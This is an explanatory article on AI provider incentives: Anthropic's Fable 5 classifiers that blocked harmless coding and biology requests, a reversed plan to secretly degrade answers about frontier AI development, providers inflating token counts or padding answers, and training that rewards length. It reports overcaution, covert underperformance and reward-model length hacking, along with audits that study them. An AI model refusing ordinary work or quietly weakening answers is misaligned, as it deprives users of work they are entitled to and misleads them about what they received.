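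By Anthropic's own account, the stricter check blocked little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. The check helped Anthropic resume selling its best public model, but it also interrupted honest programmers. Under the threshold formula, too, the case for blocking harmless requests is weak if attackers can simply use another model, because *H* is then small. But Anthropic also had to consider the consequences of another suspension.

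Programmers soon noticed the new classifier. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collects reports that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 when users asked it to look for unused lines of code. The words "security", "hook" and "unsafe" apparently triggered the switch too. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, so the classifier could interrupt a Rust programmer who had no interest in hacking. The reports come from sites such as Reddit and don't show how often the switches happened.

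Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. For everyone else, such a restriction amounts to a refusal of every request. Fortune (2026) quotes the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum, who expected the action against Anthropic to have a "chilling effect" because a similar order could cost OpenAI billions in revenue.

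### Fewer interruptions

In August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked inside and outside experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, so the vaccine researcher from the previous section would probably have seen little improvement.

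AI companies find it harder to reduce refusals of professional research requests because harmless and harmful requests can look the same. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A poisoner might ask a model for the same information.

The next large change came in September with Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the fall came from a new rule that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had previously meant to block those requests, so blocking them wasn't a mistake. The announcement doesn't give separate figures for the new rule and for mistakes that Anthropic fixed.

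The 85% figure has a similar problem. In August Anthropic applied the figure to biology fallbacks in general, and in September to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Since research questions stayed blocked, the two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from simple questions. That may well be true, because far more people ask about blood tests than about viral genomes.

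### Weakening answers in secret

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model would give deliberately worse answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage about this from the original system card. To do this, Anthropic could change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote, or make small changes to the model itself.

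The user received what looked like a normal Fable 5 answer but was one Anthropic had made worse on purpose, and presumably paid the normal price for it, which is 20 cents in the example at the start of this section. If the request had been blocked before any output, the user would have paid nothing at the time. The user could also have spent hours acting on the bad advice.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to roughly 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more than average, so the share would be smaller, but a restriction that affects very little of the total traffic can still give a few customers many bad answers.

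It wasn't clear who those customers would be. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) wrote as the developer of a small travel app who trains models to rank search results, and objected that ordinary companies now use techniques once used only by AI laboratories. Anthropic, Ready argued, had drawn no clear line between the two. A developer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or Anthropic had interfered.

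Hiding the restriction also weakened the commercial pressure to correct mistakes, because a customer who gets a poor answer may just conclude that the task is hard. Customers who see a block can complain or buy from a competitor, and Anthropic can count the complaints.

Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the practice "appalling". Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

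Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) also reproduced, was partly about false positives. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, but the innocent users it does catch have no way to know that it affected them. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might increase false positives.

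### Protecting the public or the company

Anthropic says it restricts AI development work because it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But the restriction also enforces its ban on using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic called the first version "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in its system card.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He thought the technology would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) later interpreted the company's stock market filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI can speed up its own research. A company with that plan has a lot to gain from denying rivals the same help.

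The safety reason may still be sincere, since both motives could be real. One way to separate them is to look at who can get an exemption. If the main aim is to keep dangerous abilities from careless or malicious people, a careful applicant should be able to qualify. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells security professionals and life scientists how to apply for looser safeguards, but mentions no such programme for AI developers. A rival laboratory is blocked even if it has excellent safeguards. Restrictions on biology, by contrast, cost Anthropic sales to drug companies and laboratories without holding back a competitor, which makes the safety reason easier to believe, although they also protect the company from blame for an attack.

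### Does commercial pressure remove needed refusals too?

The biology blocks that Anthropic removed in August look mostly needless. People asking about their cholesterol were never likely to build a weapon.

The September change is harder to judge. In June, Anthropic had listed finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests its classifiers were meant to block, separately from the probably harmless ones in the safety margin. Three months later, it allowed requests to find vulnerabilities. There is a good case for this, since programmers need to find flaws to fix them, and weaker models could already find some of the same ones. But Fable 5.1 is more capable than those models, and an attacker also starts by finding a flaw. Anthropic still sends requests to develop exploits to its Opus models, which limits the damage if the decision was wrong.

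Anthropic introduced the new rule with a price cut, the month before it publicly filed to sell shares, so commercial pressure is plausibly part of the explanation. But Anthropic has also tightened its checks where that was likely to annoy customers. Opus 5 answers biology questions without switching models. When Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was better at biology, it gave the newer model checks similar to Fable 5's, so some questions that Opus 5 would answer now cause a switch to another model when customers ask Opus 5.5.

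A lower refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a classifier has improved. Suppose users send a million biology requests a day, ten of them dangerous. The classifier blocks 1% of the harmless requests and catches 99% of the dangerous ones, so it makes about 10,000 mistaken blocks a day and misses a dangerous request about once every ten days. The company then retrains it and cuts the mistaken blocks to 1,500. It could announce 85% fewer blocks whether or not the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests. If it still catches 99% of them, the change helps users with no loss of safety, but if it catches only 90%, it misses about one a day, ten times as many as before.

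To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifier misses, measured on the same prompts before and after the change. Anthropic says it verified that its new biology classifier would "generally" still trigger for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no rate. It would also help to know how many of the newly allowed requests had been blocked by mistake and how many are allowed because the rule changed. Independent experts could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of requests without knowing which version of the classifier had blocked each one.

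A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as attackers learn to disguise their requests, so testers would also need to measure how long a skilled team takes to get past each version. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They could repeat the tests whenever a company loosens its checks.

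## Whether providers lengthen answers to earn more

Under metered pricing, a provider earns almost nothing from a refusal but earns more with every extra token in an answer. A provider could raise a customer's bill in three ways: by reporting more tokens than the model generated, making the model write more, or running extra work that the customer didn't need. The table uses *p* for the price of a token and *c* for the cost of serving it, as before.

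| Method | What the customer receives | Provider's gain per extra token |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting tokens that don't exist | The same text | *p* |
| Making the model write more | A longer text | *p* − *c* |
| Running unneeded work | The same answer, or a slightly better one | *p* − *c* |

False reporting is the most profitable method per token because the provider pays for no extra computing. It also breaks the contract with the customer. The other two methods are harder to condemn, since the model does the work and some of it may be useful.

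### Reporting tokens that the model did not generate

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider then claims the model used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges for them. The user sees the same word either way and can't check which tokens the model used.

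In their model, the provider's profit is the price of the reported tokens minus the costs of generating the real ones and preparing the false report. A crude false report costs almost nothing to prepare, so each invented token adds its full price to profit. For the 300-token answer used earlier, inventing 150 extra tokens would add $0.0075 to profit, while actually generating them would add $0.006.

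Competition can make this worse. A dishonest newcomer could halve its advertised price per token and report twice as many tokens. Its customers would pay the same per answer as an honest rival's, but anyone comparing price lists would choose the newcomer.

A possible defence is to make providers disclose the probability the model assigned to each token. Models rarely split words in odd ways, so a user could challenge a bill that contained such splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split. The researchers used a simple shortcut to inflate token counts for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, by up to 11.2%.

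That result came from settings that let the model choose from a very wide range of tokens, including unlikely ones. Under stricter settings, the gain fell to 1.8% and then 0.28%. All three figures come from a model running with more randomness than usual, which suits creative writing better than most business tasks. Disclosure would therefore leave some room for cheating, but often not much.

### Charging by the character

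Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. Suppose the price of an answer is the sum of its token prices. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider could earn more by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, every split must cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the total price of its characters.

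To switch to charging per character without losing income on average, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $50 per million tokens becomes $12.50 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it would cost a hundredth of a cent however the provider splits it. With token pricing, it costs a hundredth of a cent if split into two tokens and two hundredths if split into four.

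If a provider charged by the character, its computing costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a provider that had earned a 20% margin under token pricing would still have made a profit on 92.4% of answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, which includes much text in languages other than English. Speakers of those languages now pay more for the same content, and Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that charging by the character would partly correct this.

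Charging by the character stops a provider from lying about the count, but it would not remove the incentive to pad answers, as its proponents acknowledge. The provider still earns more when the model writes more. If a 1,200-character answer grows to 1,800 characters, the price rises by half, just as it does when 300 tokens grow to 450.

### Catching false counts

Outsiders could also check the counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit that works like this:

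1. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives an answer with a reported token count.
2. Using the model's own probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text.
3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count. For an honest provider, the differences are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and they average zero.
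4. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the score is multiplied by 1 + *λE*, where *E* is the difference and *λ* is a small fixed weight.
5. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider. Otherwise, the auditor sends another prompt.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers set *λ* to 0.07. If every reported count were one token too high, the score would grow by 7% with each answer and pass the threshold of 20 after 45 answers. If every count were three tokens too high, it would pass 20 after 16 answers. Real differences vary from answer to answer, which can slow detection. The threshold keeps the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. In the experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, and no honest provider's score crossed the threshold.

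However, the researchers simulated all these providers, and the auditor needs the model's token probabilities. Those are available for open models, but a company with a private model would have to give a regulator or another trusted auditor special access. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also showed that providers can defeat token audits, including this one, when the audits rely on the providers' own reports.

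Even a perfect audit of this kind would clear a provider that padded its answers, because the reported count would be correct.

### Making the model write more

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built five ways a provider could lengthen answers without telling the user, while still reporting every token honestly. Some changed the instructions or the question before the model processed them, and others changed the model or the numerical form of its input. The researchers tested each one on four open models, using 500 multiple-choice questions.

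Every method made every model's answers more than ten times as long on average. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points, from 77.9%.

The methods had very different effects on accuracy, though. One raised average accuracy to 79.8%, which suggests that some of its extra text was useful working. Another cut one model's accuracy from 83.0% to 67.6%. The researchers also asked an AI model to judge whether the answers read naturally. It accepted 97% of the answers from two of the methods but only 25% from the method that added the most text, so a provider that wanted to avoid notice would have to add less.

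The tenfold increase started from very short answers, which averaged between 4 and 28 tokens depending on the model. In the mildest case, the average answer grew from 28 tokens to 290, about the length of a long paragraph. Few people would be suspicious of a paragraph explaining the answer to a multiple-choice question, but if a 300-token email grew to 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, the person who asked for it would notice. The study shows that a provider can greatly lengthen very short answers without making them much less accurate, but not that it could multiply an ordinary customer's bill by ten.

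### An audit for padding

Chen and colleagues also found a way to look for this kind of lengthening from outside the provider. At each step, a model either writes another token or stops. The first manipulation makes the model much less likely to stop, but a second usually changes little. An answer the provider has already lengthened is therefore hard to lengthen further.

The auditor takes 20 questions and sends each one twice, as separate requests. One version is the plain question, and the other also asks the model to set out its reasoning step by step. With a normal service, the extra request should make the answer much longer. The auditor gives each question a score:

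| Effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer grows by more than about 60% | 0 |
| Answer grows by less than that | 1 |
| Answer doesn't grow | 2 |

The auditor adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is 3 or more. For example, a normal service might answer a question in 20 tokens, and in 150 when asked for its reasoning, so the question scores 0. A service that pads its answers might use 250 tokens for the plain question and 300 with reasoning, an increase of only 20%, so the question scores 1. Three questions with that score are enough for a flag.

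A provider might pad only some of its answers to avoid attention, so the researchers measured how often the audit raised an alarm as the share of padded requests rose from none to all. The 85.1% detection figure they report is the average over that range, not the chance of catching a given dishonest provider. The audit catches constant padding more often than this and occasional padding less often. With 50 questions instead of 20, the average rises to 94.4%.

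The audit rarely flagged honest services by mistake. With no standing instructions, it did so 0.02% of the time on average. The rate rose to 0.73% with instructions banning hateful or lewd content, and to 1.83% with instructions describing the model as a helpful assistant. For one of the four models, the rate with the helpful-assistant instruction was 7.3%. None of these tests included an instruction to answer thoroughly, which an honest provider might easily give, so the rate for real services could be higher.

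### Seven flags among fifteen resellers

Chen and colleagues then audited 15 live services, all third-party sellers that advertised access to OpenAI's models, and flagged seven.

| Advertised model | Services tested | Services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 |

The audit flags a service when asking for step-by-step reasoning lengthens its answers less than the audit's prediction for a normal service. A flag doesn't show the cause. Chen and colleagues say they can't see how the services work inside, and that a flag is not proof of deliberate manipulation.

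All seven flags in the table were for GPT-5 models, and none were for the older GPT-4o mini. Another possible cause is that newer models react less to a request for reasoning, perhaps because they already reason more without being asked. The researchers measured false alarms only on four much smaller open models, so nobody knows how often the audit would flag an untouched GPT-5 model. Running the audit on OpenAI's own service would help, because a flag there would make the resellers look much less suspicious.

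The choice of model can't explain all the differences, because services advertising the same model got different results. But many scores were close to the threshold. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3, and the only GPT-5.4 mini service without a flag scored 2. A different result on one question could have changed any of these outcomes. The resellers may also have used different standing instructions, or a different model from the one they advertised.

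The researchers' definition covers any undisclosed change that increases billable output, even if the provider made it to improve the answers. A reseller that quietly told the model to explain its reasoning because customers liked the results would also count. A flag is therefore a good reason for a customer to repeat the test or try another seller, but a poor basis for an accusation.

### Running work that nobody needed

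A provider can also charge for extra attempts at a problem. A model is often more accurate if it solves the same problem several times and the provider returns the most common answer. To save money, the provider can use a stopping rule that ends the attempts once one answer has a convincing lead.

Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, showed that a dishonest provider could run more attempts than its rule required and still make each one look necessary, even if it published the rule and showed the customer every attempt. Counting tokens doesn't reveal this, because the model really did generate them all. Even the best statistical test can't reliably detect the unneeded attempts from the record of a single question, although evidence from many questions might expose a provider that did this often.

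The researchers tried this on three small open models. On school-level maths and graduate-level science questions, the typical number of extra attempts was zero. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the median was between 3 and 5, but the mean was between 70 and 101, so a few questions accounted for most of the overcharging. If each attempt used 1,000 tokens at $50 per million, Llama-3.2-3B's median of 5 extra attempts would add 25 cents to the cost of a problem, and its mean of 101 would add $5.05.

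A provider can cheat most when the model gives two answers about equally often. An honest provider would also need many attempts to settle such a question, so a high number looks normal. Customers can limit their losses by capping the number of attempts or the amount they spend. The study shows only that this kind of cheating is feasible and offers no evidence that any provider does it.

A provider can do wasteful work without deceiving anyone. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that openly chooses between a quick and a slow way of answering. The quick way is right 70% of the time and costs the provider $0.25. The slow way is right 90% of the time and costs $1. The provider charges 25% more than its cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

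| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.3125 | $1.25 |
| User's benefit after paying | $1.0875 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.0625 | $0.25 |
| Combined benefit | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The slow answer is worth $0.40 more to the user than the quick one but costs $0.75 more to produce. The provider still prefers it because it earns four times the profit. The user accepts it because the only competitor's best offer is worth $0.375 after paying. If that offer were worth $0.60, the provider would have to switch to the quick answer or lose the customer.

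The researchers simulated markets using the measured performance of open models and found that this kind of behaviour made the market up to 19% inefficient, based on a comparison of the combined benefit with the best that the providers could have achieved. The simulations assume that every provider earns 25% on top of its costs, so the 19% is an illustration rather than an estimate for the real market.

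### Why people suspect the leading companies

Some people suspect that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pad their answers on purpose because they profit from each token. Suppose a company sells a trillion output tokens at $50 per million, then makes all its answers 10% longer. If serving costs $10 per million tokens, the extra text adds $4 million in profit. At the higher cost of $29 estimated earlier from Sacra's figures, it adds $2.1 million.

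Customers would also struggle to prove that the extra text was unnecessary. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether the third blood test helped. Artola Velasco and colleagues compare AI services to such goods, and point out that even closely regulated firms have exploited what their customers couldn't check, as carmakers did when they falsified emissions data.

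AI answers are only partly like this. A customer who asks for the capital of Australia can tell that three paragraphs are too many. A software company can run 500 sample tasks with an instruction to be brief and check whether the results get worse, or send the same tasks to a competing provider. Such comparisons are much harder for a long research report or a week of coding, because the customer doesn't know how much work a good result takes. Most individuals also lack a set of test tasks and the time to build one.

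### What makes deliberate padding unattractive

A customer with a large bill cares about the cost of a finished task. Suppose one model fixes a software bug with 20,000 output tokens and another needs 30,000. At $50 per million tokens, the fixes cost $1.00 and $1.50. If the wordier model's price dropped to $40, its fix would still cost $1.20. A customer who looked only at the price list would switch to the wordier model and pay more for each fix. Competition therefore limits padding only where customers compare total costs.

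Competition also limits padding less when one company is far ahead. In the model from *Test-Time Compute Games*, the leading provider can add unneeded work until the next best offer becomes better value. Padding is therefore more plausible on difficult tasks that only one company's model does well than on routine tasks that many models can handle.

Reputation also discourages providers from padding answers. A company that did so on purpose would need training decisions, experiments or instructions that many employees could see, and a leaked document would embarrass it. Anthropic itself disclosed a plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers, and protests made it drop the plan. But Qiu and colleagues take the controversy as a sign that reputation alone doesn't make providers open about what they do. Customers can't punish a practice that nobody has discovered, and small resellers have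 less reputation to lose.

A shortage of computing capacity may be a stronger restraint, because padding then displaces other paid work. Suppose a machine can produce a million tokens an hour, which sell for $50. If it is always busy, the provider earns $50 an hour however long the answers are. But the machine can serve 3,333 requests an hour with 300-token answers and only 2,222 with 450-token answers, so padding leaves 1,111 requests to wait or go to a competitor. Each padded token earns *p* − *c*, but the provider gives up the same amount on the token it displaces.

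This argument weakens if the machine is sometimes idle, since the extra tokens then displace no other work. It also weakens if the displaced work sells for less. A company that padded full-price answers at the expense of half-price batch jobs would sell the same capacity for $50 per million tokens instead of $25.

Flat subscriptions reduce the incentive further. Companies often use the same model for metered customers and subscribers, and every extra token written for a subscriber costs the company *c* and brings in no revenue. If metered customers account for a share *x* of output tokens, a company that lengthens all its answers equally gains only when *x* > *c*/*p*. At a price *p* of $50, that share would have to exceed 20% if the serving cost *c* were $10, and 58% if it were $29. The company could avoid this by padding only metered answers, but outsiders could then compare the two versions.

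### What direct evidence exists

The direct evidence of misconduct concerns resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account. The researchers calculated what each request should have cost from the gateway's published prices, allowing for discounts on cached text. Some charges differed from the published prices by as much as 62.8%. The researchers also found signs that some gateways had swapped the requested model for another or lost earlier parts of long conversations.

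*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports similar substitutions, detected by fingerprinting, which identifies a model from patterns in its answers. One seller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run.

A dishonest reseller can usually earn more by secretly swapping in a cheaper model than by padding answers. Suppose it buys tokens from OpenAI at $50 per million and sells them at $55. Padding earns it $5 per million extra tokens. If it instead uses an open model that costs $1 per million to run, it earns $54 on every million tokens it sells.

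None of these studies tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's own services for padding, so they don't show whether those companies lengthen answers to earn more. A company that is short of capacity and sells mostly to customers who watch their bills has little to gain from padding. It is more reasonable to suspect a company with spare capacity and a clear lead over its competitors.

Outsiders could test whether a provider lengthens answers to earn more by sending the same questions to the same model through a pay-per-token service and a flat-rate subscription, with instructions as similar as possible. Consistently longer answers from the pay-per-token service would be suspicious. So would answers that grew whenever the provider had spare capacity and shrank when it ran short. Long answers alone would prove little, because training can make a model wordy without anyone intending to raise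 the bill.

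## How training makes answers long

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people often prefer longer answers. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose", partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

### From a rater's choice to a longer answer

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate sample answers. Preference training comes next. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works like this:

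1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a rater ranks them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rater's choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point.

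If raters choose longer answers a little more often, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The third step then amplifies the error. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on their scores, *R*:

*P*(A preferred) = *e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B))

If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. In theory, the third step ends up multiplying each answer's original probability by *e*^(*R*/*λ*), where *R* is the answer's score and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues used a *λ* of 0.04 in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). At that value, the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's rises about 25,000-fold. Real training stops well short of this, but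 it can still turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency for the model to write long answers.

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect on three training datasets. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training, so any rise in score had to come from something other than length.

| Training data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of score gain not due to length |
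|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, rated by people | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions, rated by upvotes | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations, with automatic ratings | 59 | 94 | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On the general questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the full reward. These raters were AI models that may have favoured long answers themselves. But length didn't fully explain their preferences, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

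The original ratings favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model had apparently learned to score answers mostly by length. When the researchers balanced the general questions so that long and short answers were preferred equally often, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

Other early work found the same bias in other reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers and found that scores rose with length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) took answers from GPT-4, made a more detailed and a more concise version of each, and scored all three with ten reward models. All ten gave lower scores as the answers got shorter. Some of the difference may be justified, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025)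 cautions that people may want longer answers to some questions, so a reward model that ignores length may also be wrong.

Newer training methods also lengthen answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on raters' choices, without a reward model. In *BA-DPO* (2026), it lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68. Another method, often used for maths and code, spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. The effect was small in *R²PO* (2026), where wrong answers to school maths problems averaged 295 tokens with this method and 281 for a baseline model. Correct answers averaged about 212 tokens for both.

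### Correcting the bias

Developers can correct for length in the training data, the reward or the tests they use to compare models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, corrected its data. In a fifth of the comparisons judged by a GPT model, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For its chat data, the institute kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less.

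This made answers much shorter but lowered scores on some tests, especially in maths, where writing out more steps helps. The institute's staff almost always preferred the model with shorter answers when they tried both, so they accepted the lower scores. After a final round of training, that model performed better. The developers suspect it made better use of the fixed number of tokens allowed per answer in that round.

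Tests need correcting as well, because developers often use AI judges to compare models, and a judge biased towards long answers makes a wordy model look good. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used test, fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from length and other factors. It then removes the length term to estimate what the judge would have chosen between answers of equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) warned that developers might still find ways to game the corrected score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that three still favoured padded answers, while Claude marked them down slightly.

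The most direct correction is to subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small Llama model. Under the strongest penalty, each 100 tokens cost 8 points:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

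Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have thought the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low, and so pushes the model towards sounding sure. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect. Their demonstration used one small model, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller in other models.

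Corrections for length bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one. The correct answer was either concise (about 171 words) or wordy (about 477). An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Similarly, one of the corrections in *BA-DPO* removed most of the added length but left the model with a slight preference for the shorter answer in pairs where raters had preferred the longer one.

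Researchers disagree about whether to penalise length when training models to reason. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports that penalties made training collapse, because they punished tokens the model needed to reach the right answer. A fixed token limit worked better, since it did not penalise tokens within the limit. But two recent commercial models were trained successfully with length penalties. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers deduct points from correct answers that are much longer than the others, but only on problems the model solves often enough. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a capped penalty that is stronger when the user asks for less effort. These safeguards may have prevented a collapse.

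### YapBench

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. Sixty are empty or unclear messages, such as "help" or "42", where the model should reply briefly or ask what the user wants. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. The researchers tested 62 models, some with reasoning both on and off, making 76 versions in total.

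For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on the prompt is the number of extra characters it writes:

excess length = max(0, *L* − *B*)

*L* is the length of the model's answer, and *B* is the length of the shortest sufficient one. One of their example prompts is a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the shortest sufficient answer is "0", a single character. A wordy answer gives the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, mentions standard pressure, and adds that impurities or changes in pressure can shift the freezing point. It has 147 characters, so its excess length is 146. The note about impurities and pressure makes up more than half of the excess.

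A model's overall score is the average of its median excess on the three kinds of prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did best with 22.7 characters. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did worst with 1,427, or 63 times as many. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

A model's overall score doesn't show how much its extra length varies with the type of prompt. GPT-5 wrote only 8.5 extra characters on a typical factual question, the fewest of any model, but 272.5 in reply to a typical unclear message. When asked about "42", Google's Gemini 3 Flash discussed a science fiction novel, the metal molybdenum, rainbows and a baseball player.

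The researchers also calculated a "YapTax", the cost of the extra output tokens across 1,000 prompts at prices from the end of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at $2.71. GPT-4 gave the third-shortest answers but had the ninth-highest tax, at $1.39, partly because its tokens were expensive. GLM-4.5 wasn't among the ten most expensive. The measure leaves out hidden reasoning tokens where providers report them separately, so it can understate what a customer pays.

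YapBench doesn't yet measure refusals. Borisov and colleagues plan to add harmful requests that call for a short, firm refusal, which would show whether models pad their refusals with boilerplate caveats.

The paper comes from tabularis.ai, a company that made none of the models in the ranking. The study's main limit is its choice of prompts. A model that adds three paragraphs to a one-line command may still write a legal summary of the right length. A beginner may also want the command explained, and the researchers acknowledge that people can disagree about the shortest sufficient answer. They plan to add tasks where detail helps. They also sent the prompts without standing instructions, so the same models may be more or less wordy in a chat app.

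### Does politeness save money?

Small changes in a question can also affect the length of the answer. At the University of Iowa, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath tested the effect of politeness (*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, 2025). They took questions people had asked ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite the polite ones as non-polite and the others as polite. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept the 15,961 pairs that differed by no more than five tokens and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo.

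Answers to the polite versions averaged 483.4 tokens and answers to the others 495.7, a difference of 12.4 tokens, or 2.5%. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for question length, is 14.4 tokens. Polite questions were two tokens longer on average, and longer questions tended to get longer answers. The unadjusted figure is more relevant to a customer's bill, because adding "please" also lengthens the question.

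The shorter answers didn't seem to be worse. In a survey, 401 people rated the answers to polite questions 5.26 out of 7 for quality and the others 5.37, a difference that could easily be chance. But the survey covered only 20 pairs of questions and left out technical ones.

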